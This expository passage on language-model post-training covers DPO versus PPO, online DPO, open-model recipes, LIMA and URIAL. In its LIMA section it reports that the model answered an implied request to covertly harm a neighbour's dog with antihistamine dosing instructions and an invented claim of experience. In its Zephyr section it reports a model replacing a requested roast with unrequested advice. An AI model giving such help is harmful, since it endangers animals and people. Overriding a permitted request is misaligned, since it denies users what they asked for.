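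Pairs that the policy still gets wrong influence training the most. The size of each update is proportional to σ(−margin), a weight that is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 in the example. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

The derivation shows that DPO and KL-penalized reinforcement learning have the same optimal policy, but it doesn't guarantee that either method will find that policy from a limited set of comparisons.

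### When the chosen answer becomes less probable

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less probable. Suppose the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 1 instead of rising by 2, while the rejected answer's falls by 6. The margin is again 0.5 and the loss again 0.47, but the chosen answer is now only 37% as probable as before. The probability that both answers lost must have gone to other answers, which no one has compared.

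Developers usually fix this by adding the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer to DPO's loss. The added term rises whenever that answer becomes less probable, so the model is trained partly to imitate good answers. Meta gave the term a weight of 0.2 for its Llama 3 models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports a similar term for the Ling models.

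Meta ran into another problem with the same origin. Its models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Chosen and rejected answers share some tokens, such as the special markers that end a message, and the loss raises the probability of these tokens in the chosen answer and lowers it in the rejected one. Meta's researchers suspected that this conflict caused the problem, so they excluded the markers from the loss.

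A low β can also let the policy drift too far from the reference model. In one experiment in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained with β = 0.05 ended its answers by counting upwards or repeating itself, so the researchers raised β to 0.2 for that experiment. Developers who use DPO don't have to run PPO, but they still have to do some tuning.

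### DPO against PPO in the original paper

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In their most controlled test, the models continued film reviews in a positive tone. A classifier supplied the true reward, so they could measure how much reward each method achieved at a given KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved more than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Since the two methods have the same ideal policy, PPO's shortfall in that case must have come from the optimization, not from errors in a learned reward model.

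"Direct Preference Optimization" also used the Reddit summaries and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected at OpenAI. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best temperature. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. People who compared the two methods' Reddit summaries chose DPO's 58% of the time.

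The PPO model was not an especially strong baseline, however. In the same human study, raters preferred the SFT model's summaries to PPO's 43% of the time, so PPO had improved only modestly on supervised training. In the third test, single replies in a dialogue, the researchers could not get the available PPO model to do better than its base model, so they used best-of-128 as a stand-in for PPO. DPO did about as well or better. These results made DPO a credible alternative, but only later controlled comparisons tested it against better PPO runs.

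One baseline in the DPO paper imitated the better answers in the comparison data, an idea that Ouyang and colleagues had left open. On the Reddit summaries, it did not significantly improve on the SFT model. DPO did improve on the SFT model using the same comparisons, so the model evidently learned something from the rejected answers that it did not learn from the chosen ones alone. However, this result comes from a single task and a small model, and FeedME filtered more strictly, keeping only answers with the top rating.

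### Longer answers

When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 in the same experiments only which summary was better, it chose longer and more repetitive ones than people did. So they also asked it which summary was more concise, and its choices came closer to people's.

A policy that learns from such a judge will learn to write long answers. This can happen with any method that uses preference data, but DPO's loss may make it worse. An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. If the policy makes every token 1% more probable, the log-ratio of a 40-token answer rises by about 0.4, and that of a 400-token answer by about 4. When the chosen answer is much longer than the rejected one, the policy can reduce the loss through many tiny changes that have little to do with quality.

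To correct for this, the Ling team experimented with a length term in the DPO loss. The Japanese project LLM-jp instead filtered its data, removing every pair in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). Filtering is simple, but it also discards pairs in which the longer answer was better because it said more.

### What open developers did with DPO

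DPO spread first among developers who publish their models. An early example is Zephyr, a chat model trained by SFT and then DPO, with no reinforcement learning. Its developers called both stages "distilled" because other language models supplied the answers and the judgements. A sample in *Zephyr* (2023) shows how much DPO could change a model's answers. Asked to roast the user, the model after SFT mocked the user's cooking and taste in music. After DPO, it gave a kinder answer that wasn't what the user had asked for, offering "constructive criticism" and advice on communication skills.

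Zephyr and Tulu 2, another open model from 2023, did well on tests of chat quality. But *Tulu 3* notes that both still trailed stronger models on mathematics and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. We can't attribute this to the lack of reinforcement learning, because the stronger models also had different base models and data.

Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, is better evidence of what a developer can do without PPO. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta had ample money and experience with PPO from Llama 2. In each of six rounds of post-training, annotators compared answers from different models, and Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. It then used rejection sampling to select from 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, fine-tuned the pretrained model on the selected answers and other data, and finished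 with DPO, without a reinforcement learning stage.

Meta also tried PPO, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that DPO required less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so readers can't judge how large the difference was or how hard Meta tried to tune PPO. Meta's choice is still some evidence for DPO, since the company had good reason to use the better method.

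Meta also trained DPO mainly on the newest comparisons, whose answers came from the best models of the preceding rounds. This kept the training data closer to what the current policy would write than in the basic method, which can rely on an old dataset. Llama 3 is therefore evidence that an assistant can be trained without PPO, but not without regularly collecting new samples.

For programming, Meta also checked solutions automatically. It generated about a million coding dialogues, ran the solutions through code analysis and unit tests, asked the model to correct the ones that failed, and fine-tuned it on the dialogues whose solutions passed. A fifth of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. Developers now use similar checks as rewards in reinforcement learning, but Meta used them to filter demonstrations.

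### Reinforcement learning returns as a last stage

Later in 2024, the Allen Institute for AI brought back reinforcement learning in its Tulu 3 recipe, which consists of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last stage was for skills such as mathematics and following precise instructions, on which the earlier open models had lagged. The recipe still used DPO for preferences about style and helpfulness.

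The institute followed the same order for its OLMo 2 models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the final stage notably improved results on its evaluations for both the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models. In *Olmo 3* (2025), preference tuning again comes between SFT and reinforcement learning for both the Instruct models and the Think models, which reason at length before they answer. The institute also trained a separate set of models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

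This order has since become common. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect the data used in post-training, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical parts of a modern recipe. Two recipes from 2026 each leave out one of the three.

The developers of Mellum 2 went straight from SFT to reinforcement learning. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), they didn't need a reward model, whose errors might have drowned out the useful signal, because a program could check the answer to every prompt in the reinforcement learning training set. Meta did the reverse with Llama 3, keeping the preference data and dropping the reinforcement learning optimizer.

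LLM-jp, by contrast, used SFT and DPO without reinforcement learning, even though its models reason before they answer. Its models did well on conversation and less well on hard problems. The table compares its larger, 32-billion-parameter model with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. GPT-5.4 judged the conversation tests.

| Test | LLM-jp-4 32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Japanese conversation (out of 10) | 7.82 | 7.33 |
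| MT-Bench, English conversation (out of 10) | 7.86 | 7.85 |
| AnswerCarefully, safety in Japanese (out of 5) | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science in English | 52% | 67% |

On AIME, a mathematics competition, the LLM-jp model solved 40% of the 2024 problems and 30% of the 2025 ones, fewer than gpt-oss-20b or the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. These results fit the idea that SFT and DPO suffice for conversation but reinforcement learning helps with reasoning. The evidence is only suggestive, because the models also differ in pretraining and in how much Japanese they learned. The LLM-jp model also matched only gpt-oss-20b in conversation, not the best assistants. GPT-5.4 scored close to 9 on both conversation tests, although it was grading its own answers.

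### The judge that remains

DPO removes the reinforcement learning algorithm, but people or an automated system must still judge which answers are better. Meta paid people to make these judgments for Llama 3. The annotators also rated how strongly they preferred one answer to the other, and sometimes edited the better one to improve it. Meta discarded pairs in which the answers were about equally good.

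Many developers now use a model to judge which answers are better. The Ling team chose its DPO pairs with the help of both a language model and a reward model, even though DPO was meant to make the reward model unnecessary. For LLM-jp-4, the project sampled four answers to each prompt from its own SFT model, and gpt-oss-120b, a larger OpenAI model, scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, provided that the best scored at least 7 and the two were at least two points apart. Safety prompts had a separate five-point scale. This produced about 155,000 pairs for the smaller LLM-jp-4 model and 144,000 for the larger one.

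This procedure is nearly the same as rejection sampling until the answers are scored, but DPO learns from the worst answer as well as the best. In LLM-jp's case, the judge model had also written most of the reasoning and answers that the model was trained on during SFT. The project used no reinforcement learning in its own post-training, but it relied heavily on another company's finished assistant.

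## Why training on fresh samples beats training on a fixed dataset

Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of existing comparisons. In controlled experiments, it usually does worse than methods that train a reward model and use it to score new answers from the model being trained, even when both start from the same human judgements. Meta and the LLM-jp project instead ran DPO on answers written by their own recent models.

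Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) explain why this is odd in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. A reward model gets its information about people's preferences from the comparisons used to train it, and nobody has looked at the new answers it scores. According to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can lose information about the source but never add any. Training through a reward model should therefore have no advantage over DPO, which uses the comparisons directly.

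### Two routes to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues also prove that under certain conditions RLHF and DPO produce the same policy. Both fit a reward function to the comparisons, but RLHF uses a separate reward model, while DPO uses the reward that its policy implies.

Suppose RLHF's reward model can represent exactly the reward functions implied by the policies DPO can represent. Both methods then search the same set of functions for the best fit to the same data, so they find the same one. RLHF then optimizes a policy for that reward function, but DPO has already found that policy, so both methods end with the same result.

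The proof also assumes that each search finds the exact optimum and that the network can represent the best policy. It does not depend on the number or variety of comparisons. The proof goes further than the original derivation of DPO, which showed only that the methods share an optimal policy for a given reward. Since the methods' results differ in practice, at least one assumption must fail. The assumption of matching sets of functions is not obviously the one that fails, because developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy and change only the last layer.

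### How much better PPO did than DPO

Ivison and colleagues trained Tulu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, with both PPO and DPO on five preference datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on the same comparisons as the DPO policy. The table shows average scores over 11 benchmarks. The SFT model they started from averaged 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (votes by volunteers) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
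| StackExchange (votes on web posts) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher every time, but by only 0.7 points on average. Its scores were 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. The PPO models were far more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step, which may explain the gain in reasoning.

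The data mattered much more than the algorithm. Switching from the worst of these datasets to the best raised DPO's score by 6.3 points, nine times the average gain from switching to PPO. DPO with UltraFeedback also beat PPO with any of the other four datasets. In a wider test of DPO on 14 datasets, scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and three datasets left the model worse than it had been after SFT. The lowest score came from a later set of Chatbot Arena votes, which cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1.

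Xu, Fu and colleagues found a clearer advantage for PPO in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Anthropic's comparisons and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. PPO's answers won 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied.

Xu and colleagues also showed how badly PPO can do with poor settings. After SFT, a 34-billion-parameter model could solve 38.6% of the introductory programming problems in the APPS benchmark, given five attempts at each. PPO with a small batch size cut this to 18.0%. They then rescaled PPO's estimates of how much better each answer did than expected, enlarged the batches and slowly updated the reference model toward the policy. With all three changes, PPO reached 44.4%. Comparing DPO with a poorly tuned PPO could easily make DPO look like the better method.

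Neither set of experiments explains PPO's advantage, because PPO and DPO differ in three parts of the recipe at once.

### Changing only the answers

Swamy and colleagues used DPO's loss in both arms so that differences between optimizers wouldn't affect the comparison. They trained models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, on the Reddit summaries and human comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 experiment. The offline arm ran DPO directly on about 93,000 comparisons.

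For the online arm, Swamy and colleagues trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. They then sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on pairs of the best and worst summaries, a method called online DPO. To save computation, they sampled only once, from the policy they started with, though some versions of the method sample continuously during training.

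With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's. Training offline DPO for a second pass over the comparisons did not close the gap, but a round of online DPO improved the finished offline model without any new human data. Poor tuning of offline DPO is unlikely to explain the gap, since Swamy and colleagues spent a lot of time on its settings and obtained much higher scores than earlier papers had.

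In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison at Google DeepMind, but with continuous sampling. Both the online and offline training used IPO, a close relative of DPO with a squared loss. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human raters in relabelling four public datasets and judging the results. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policies generally won more often. They also reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, though the difference was small on two. Most of the policies had only 770 million parameters, but the gap narrowed slowly as policy size increased to 11 billion.

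They then saved every labeled pair of answers from the online run and used the pairs as a fixed dataset. Training on them in the original order reproduced the online policy, as expected. But when they shuffled the pairs, the result was little better than ordinary offline training on most of the datasets. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result.

The shuffled data contained the same answers and judgements as the online data, so the difference must come from when the policy saw them. In the online run, the policy trained on pairs it had just generated. The pairs need not match the current policy perfectly, since a little shuffling did no harm. The loss also matters, because when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with simple imitation of the better answer in each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as fresh data.

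Training on high-quality answers did not make up for the lack of fresh ones. Tang and colleagues sampled new pairs of answers from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and trained the SFT model on them offline, but it improved only slightly. Pairs with at least one answer from the SFT model itself worked better.

A developer can also reduce the mismatch by first training the model to produce answers like those in the dataset. Xu and colleagues ran DPO on a dataset of safety comparisons, starting from a model trained on unrelated demonstrations, and 55.4% of the resulting model's answers were safe. The share rose to 71.8% when they fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe answers before running DPO.

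### Why fresh answers might help

Tang and colleagues conclude that the act of sampling from the current policy produces the advantage. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why sampling helps. All the new labels come from the reward model, and one could in principle calculate the optimal policy for that reward model without sampling.

Fresh samples might still save computation, just as filling in a few more squares makes a Sudoku easier to solve even if the printed numbers already determine the solution. To test this, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the online training data by adding new posts, with summaries from the policy and labels from the reward model. The win rate hardly changed, which counts against the idea but doesn't rule it out, because the original number of samples may already have been enough to get the benefit.

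Another explanation is that a fixed dataset doesn't cover every answer a model could give. Xu and colleagues give a simple example with three possible answers. The reference model gives A half the time, B half the time, and never C, and the dataset contains a single comparison, in which A beats B. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever B has zero probability, so a policy that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% fits the data perfectly. RLHF would never choose this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for giving an answer that the reference model never gives.

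Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this into a general result. Let C be the largest ratio between the probability that a trained policy gives an answer and the probability that the reference model gives it. If the reference model gives an answer once in a million times and the policy gives it once in a hundred, the ratio is 10,000, and a dataset sampled from the reference model probably has no example of that answer. Let ε be the mean squared error of the learned reward on answers like those in the dataset. For both methods, Song and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the optimal policy is at most of the order of

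C · √ε

C must cover every possible policy for DPO but only policies close to the reference model for RLHF, because RLHF calculates the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. If rewards lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy cannot exceed 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats. DPO has no such limit, since its loss compares the policy with the reference model only on answers in the dataset.

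If this is right, fresh samples should help even without scores. Song and colleagues tested this with their method, HyPO, which trains on the old comparisons with DPO's loss and adds a KL penalty calculated on new, unscored samples. On the Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4% to 50.5%, and that of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42.2% to 46.4%. The larger model's KL divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, so coverage probably explains only part of PPO's advantage.

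Other experiments also suggest that coverage matters. Swamy and colleagues write that a 2024 study by Tajwar and colleagues argues that online methods do better when the answers the reward model scores highest lie outside the dataset. Tang and colleagues report that the same study found no clear advantage when those answers lay inside it.

Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes but doubt that it is the main cause. One of their reasons is that both arms of their experiment used the same form of regularization and still produced different results. This is not a strong argument, because DPO's regularization acts only on the answers in the training pairs. In the online arm, those answers came from the policy itself, so the same formula may have restrained the policy better. SimPO gives them a better argument, because it is a variant of DPO that does well on several benchmarks without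 using a reference model.

Reward models may also make better use of varied data than policies do. The Reddit summaries that people compared came from many different models, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset using only pairs from their SFT model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. A round of online DPO still improved the model after offline training had finished, which suggests that the improvement does not require varied data.

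But in the same experiment, online DPO that started from the SFT model only roughly matched offline DPO. Here the offline pairs also came from the SFT model, so they were as fresh as the online ones. This suggests that much of the original 10-to-12-point gap came from the mismatch between the old summaries and the policy.

Finally, reward models may score unfamiliar answers more accurately than policies do. Swamy and colleagues compared three models of the same size, trained from the same checkpoint on the same comparisons. The first was an ordinary reward model, which gives a whole answer a single score. The second was a policy that scored an answer by summing its token log-probabilities. The third was a DPO policy, which scores an answer by its log-probability relative to the reference model. The ordinary reward model was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, and the DPO policy was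 the least. The ranking was the same when each model was used to pick the best of many new summaries. Reward models therefore seem to learn more from the same data, though these results don't explain why.

### Judging can be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good judge is often simpler than a good writer, a difference they call the generation-verification gap. In their maze example, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, and a learner could work out this rule from a few good and bad routes. But to produce a route, the learner has to know which way to turn at every point, and learning that directly would take examples from all over the maze.

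An assistant's work may also be easier to judge than to do. Seeing that a summary has left out the main point of a post is often easier than writing a good summary, which requires choosing every word. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, and the probability it learns for each token has to reflect the quality of all the ways the answer might continue. The two-stage method uses the comparisons only to train a reward model, then samples answers from the policy and trains it to score well under that model. This second step requires computation but no additional human data.

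On this account, the two-stage method does better because it considers only policies that are optimal for some fairly simple reward function, while DPO has to search among all policies. The fresh samples add no information about people's preferences. The equivalence theorem would still hold if both methods fitted the data exactly over the same functions. In practice, neural networks tend to find simple functions first, so a limited number of comparisons may be enough to learn a good reward model but not a good policy.

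Some direct evidence suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. When Swamy and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one of the same size. A much larger one did no better than the same-size model.

### Two tasks on which the advantage disappeared

If this explanation is correct, online DPO should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first limited summaries to two words, which left almost nothing to plan and made writing about as simple as judging. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by at most about one percentage point.

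In the other test, they made judging harder by replacing preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that roughly counts how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a summary written by a person. Judging by this metric requires the human summary of each post, and a model that has it can copy it. Online DPO did no better than offline DPO. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the model had not reached its limit.

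Both results are as predicted, and the other explanations don't obviously predict them. But each test also changed other things. The policy sampled its 25 two-word summaries at a low temperature, so they may have been nearly identical, leaving online DPO with little to learn from. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have ranked the summaries badly, which would hurt online training regardless of why it usually does better.

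The explanation also implies that offline DPO should catch up once it has enough comparisons to learn the writer directly. Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of data up to the full dataset, but the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points. They say summarization probably needs far more data than they had. That may be true, but the prediction is still unconfirmed.

The shuffling experiment by Tang and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Their shuffled dataset included all the preference model's judgements on the online answers, so the offline policy benefited from a simple judge, but it still performed much worse than the online policy on most datasets. A good judge is apparently not enough if the policy learns from answers that earlier or later versions of it would give, but the current one would not.

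### Online DPO compared with PPO

Swamy and colleagues subtitled their paper *The Value of Reinforcement Learning in Fine-Tuning*, but none of its experiments used PPO. The online arm used a reward model and fresh samples, but it trained the policy with the same classification loss as the offline arm. The results therefore support the reward model and fresh samples in the 2022 recipe, but they don't test its optimizer. Tang and colleagues note that an offline algorithm becomes effectively online if the developer keeps updating its data, which is close to what Meta did with Llama 3.

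Xu and colleagues compared PPO with online DPO run in repeated rounds. For conversation and safety, they sampled new answers from the latest policy in each round, labelled them with a reward model and ran DPO again. For programming, automatic tests replaced the reward model.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Repeated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
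| Safety, share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness on the safety dataset, relative to a published model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved | 38.6% | not given | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, harder problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In conversation, repeated DPO closed about three fifths of the gap between DPO and PPO. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred PPO 36% of the time and repeated DPO 28%, with 36% ties. On the safety dataset, both produced almost entirely safe answers, but PPO's were much more helpful. So fresh samples and a reward model recover much of PPO's advantage in ordinary conversation, though PPO may have a further advantage of its own. The evidence for that further advantage comes from one team, which had worked hard on tuning PPO.

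PPO's lead was largest in programming, where both forms of DPO left the model worse than it was after SFT. On CodeContests, basic DPO trained the model on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, and the model then wrote meaningless code. For repeated DPO on APPS, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs for each problem, but when all five failed they used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer. PPO trained the model only on its own attempts, with a reward of 10 for passing every test and zero otherwise. Because the reward came from tests, the programming results are evidence about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, not about learning from human preferences.

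## Fine-tuning on a small set of curated answers

PPO, rejection sampling and DPO all use judgements about which answers are better. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) did without them in *LIMA* (short for "Less Is More for Alignment"). They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts and answers, using the ordinary SFT loss and no further training. OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-3 on a small values-targeted dataset in 2021, but Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA as a general assistant, against the best commercial products of the time.

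### A thousand examples

Three quarters of the examples came from websites where people write for each other.

| Source | Examples | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange forums on science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Other Stack Exchange forums | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's forum for short fiction | 150 | 274 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |
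| Super-Natural Instructions, a set of academic language tasks | 50 | 92 |

The set contained about 750,000 tokens, nearly half of them from wikiHow. Zhou and colleagues wanted varied prompts but answers in a uniform style. They took only top Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10, and discarded any that were very short, very long, written in the first person or dependent on other answers. They often acknowledged the question before answering it in the answers they wrote themselves.

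These demonstrations were much longer than the terse ones OpenAI's labelers wrote for InstructGPT, so LIMA and the InstructGPT baseline were trained on different kinds of answers as well as different numbers.

Human preferences also helped determine the data. A Stack Exchange score counts readers' votes, so filtering by score was rather like FeedME, which kept the answers that labelers had rated highest. Zhou and colleagues also used 50 further prompts to decide by hand when to stop training, because the usual measure of fit got worse while the answers got better. But they used no reward model, and LIMA was never trained on a rejected answer.

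### LIMA against the commercial assistants

To test LIMA, Zhou and colleagues took 70 prompts from Reddit, and a second group of the paper's authors wrote another 230. Crowdworkers saw LIMA's answer next to another model's and either chose the better one or declared a tie.

| Rival | LIMA preferred or tied | Rival preferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% | 57% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% | 54% |
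| Bard (Google) | 58% | 42% |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 65% | 35% |

The paper's summary gives the figures in the middle column, which count every tie in LIMA's favour. The 43% against GPT-4 means crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. If 20% of the comparisons had been ties, for example, LIMA would have won only 23% outright. As the judge, GPT-4 preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19% of the time.

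LIMA, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, did better than text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO, and sometimes beat the best assistant available at the time. Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers without comparing them to other models' answers, and judged 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and six failures. The failure rate was somewhat higher, four out of 20, on prompts unlike anything in the training data.

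### Quality, variety and number

To find out which properties of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues trained smaller LLaMA models, with 7 billion parameters, on different datasets. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 6.

Quality clearly mattered, as a model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples scored half a point higher than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered ones. Variety seemed to help too, since the filtered Stack Exchange data also beat 2,000 examples from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the two sites differ in other ways. Adding more examples of the same kind did not help, even with 16 times as many.

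The researchers had more success adding a few examples of a new kind. The original 1,000 examples contained no multi-turn conversations, and in six of ten live conversations LIMA failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges. They then wrote ten dialogues, adapted another 20 from Stack Exchange comments, and trained LLaMA again on all 1,030 examples. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to one in 46.

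The test used only ten conversations, and both models started from the same ten prompts. But the improvement is large, and 30 dialogues are very unlikely to have taught LLaMA how conversations work. Zhou and colleagues plausibly conclude that it had learned this in pretraining and needed only a little training to use it.

### What the comparison leaves open

None of the four commercial assistants was built on LLaMA. LIMA may have beaten text-davinci-003 because fine-tuning on its demonstrations worked better than OpenAI's whole recipe, or because LLaMA was a better base model. Deciding between these explanations would require collecting preference data for LLaMA 65B, training it with PPO and comparing the result with LIMA, which Zhou and colleagues did not do. The only model they compared with LIMA that shared its base model was a version of Alpaca, which they trained on 52,000 model-written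 answers. Crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA's answers, which is good evidence for careful selection of data but not much evidence about reinforcement learning, since both models were trained only with supervised learning.

The test prompts probably favoured LIMA. One group of authors wrote the training prompts and another wrote the test prompts, but according to a footnote there was "significant contact between the groups" beforehand, which left traces in the data. Of the 50 prompts behind the graded answers, 43 had a training example in a related format. However, the commercial assistants may have trained on millions of real users' prompts, as Zhou and colleagues point out. In the InstructGPT experiment, the bias favoured reinforcement learning, because the prompts used for it resembled the test prompts more than the supervised ones did.

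The prompts were also short, averaging about 30 tokens, and the main comparison used one answer to each. Product users send long documents, argue with the answers and try again. Zhou and colleagues say that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product, and an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often produce a weak answer.

LIMA's training set included 13 prompts with some toxic or malicious content, and the researchers answered these with full or partial refusals that gave reasons. On 30 sensitive test prompts, LIMA responded safely to 24, or 80%. It responded safely to only six of the ten malicious prompts, compared with 18 of the other 20. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but it did worse when the user's intent was only implied. One user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog that would "look natural". LIMA's response recommended an antihistamine,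 with instructions for using it and a claim to have used it on dogs before.

The test included only ten malicious prompts, so the true rate of safe responses to such prompts could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 85%. Still, few companies would release an assistant on that evidence.

LIMA is more convincing as evidence on whether assistants need to learn from the output of models trained with reinforcement learning. People wrote almost all of its demonstrations, and Meta released LLaMA, its base model, less than three months after ChatGPT appeared, so LLaMA's pretraining data could not have contained much chatbot text. The fine-tuned model was clearly an assistant, though weaker than GPT-4 or Claude.

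### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain their results with what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough, because the model only has to pick out a style it has already learned.

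In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared aligned models with their base models, token by token. They had Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

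The base model ranked the aligned model's chosen token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the exceptions were words that conveyed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", while the facts in an answer mostly came from tokens that the base model would have chosen anyway. The two models also differed more at the start of an answer than later. Lin and colleagues found similar patterns in two models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone.

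However, the base model in this test always had the chat model's earlier words in its context. Once an answer has begun "Thank you for asking! The", even a base model will probably answer the question. The agreement rate therefore overstates how similar the models would be if each wrote its own answer. The remaining 22.3% of tokens also matter, because they amount to about 45 tokens in a 200-token answer, and one of them may decide whether the model refuses.

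### Three examples in a prompt

If alignment mostly selects a style, a prompt might be enough to align a model without any training. Anthropic had tried this in 2021 with 14 sample conversations. Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, used only three, along with a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, for a total of 1,011 tokens. In one example, the assistant refuses to help torture a friend who stole money. In another, it advises a detective on questioning a suspect, and in the third, it lists types of renewable energy. The assistant greets the user in its answers and uses numbered points in the longer ones.

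GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model scored 4.74, while Meta's chat version, trained with PPO, scored 4.67. The smaller Llama 2 base model scored 4.33 with the examples and 2.90 without them, while its chat version scored 4.47.

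More surprisingly, the larger Llama 2 base model's safety score rose from 1.50 with a plain template to 4.88 with only the description and the renewable energy example. Since that example has nothing to do with refusing, the written description presumably produced most of the increase. The model must already have learned much about what a responsible assistant would decline to do during pretraining.

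Lin and colleagues don't recommend replacing fine-tuning for every task, and they name coding, mathematics and interactive agents as tasks that may still need it. They also took the description in their prompt from Llama 2's chat model, and restyled their examples after noticing that people liked the structured, polite answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4. URIAL shows that a base model can do without reinforcement learning once somebody knows what to put in the prompt, but Lin and colleagues had learned some of that from models trained with reinforcement learning.

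### Answers without questions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA's answers without the prompts, to test whether a model could learn to follow instructions from answers alone. They compared it with the same base model fine-tuned on both prompts and answers, using AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges pairs of answers and the results are corrected for length. The model trained only on answers won 43.3% of the time against the model trained on both, while the base model without fine-tuning won 2.4%.

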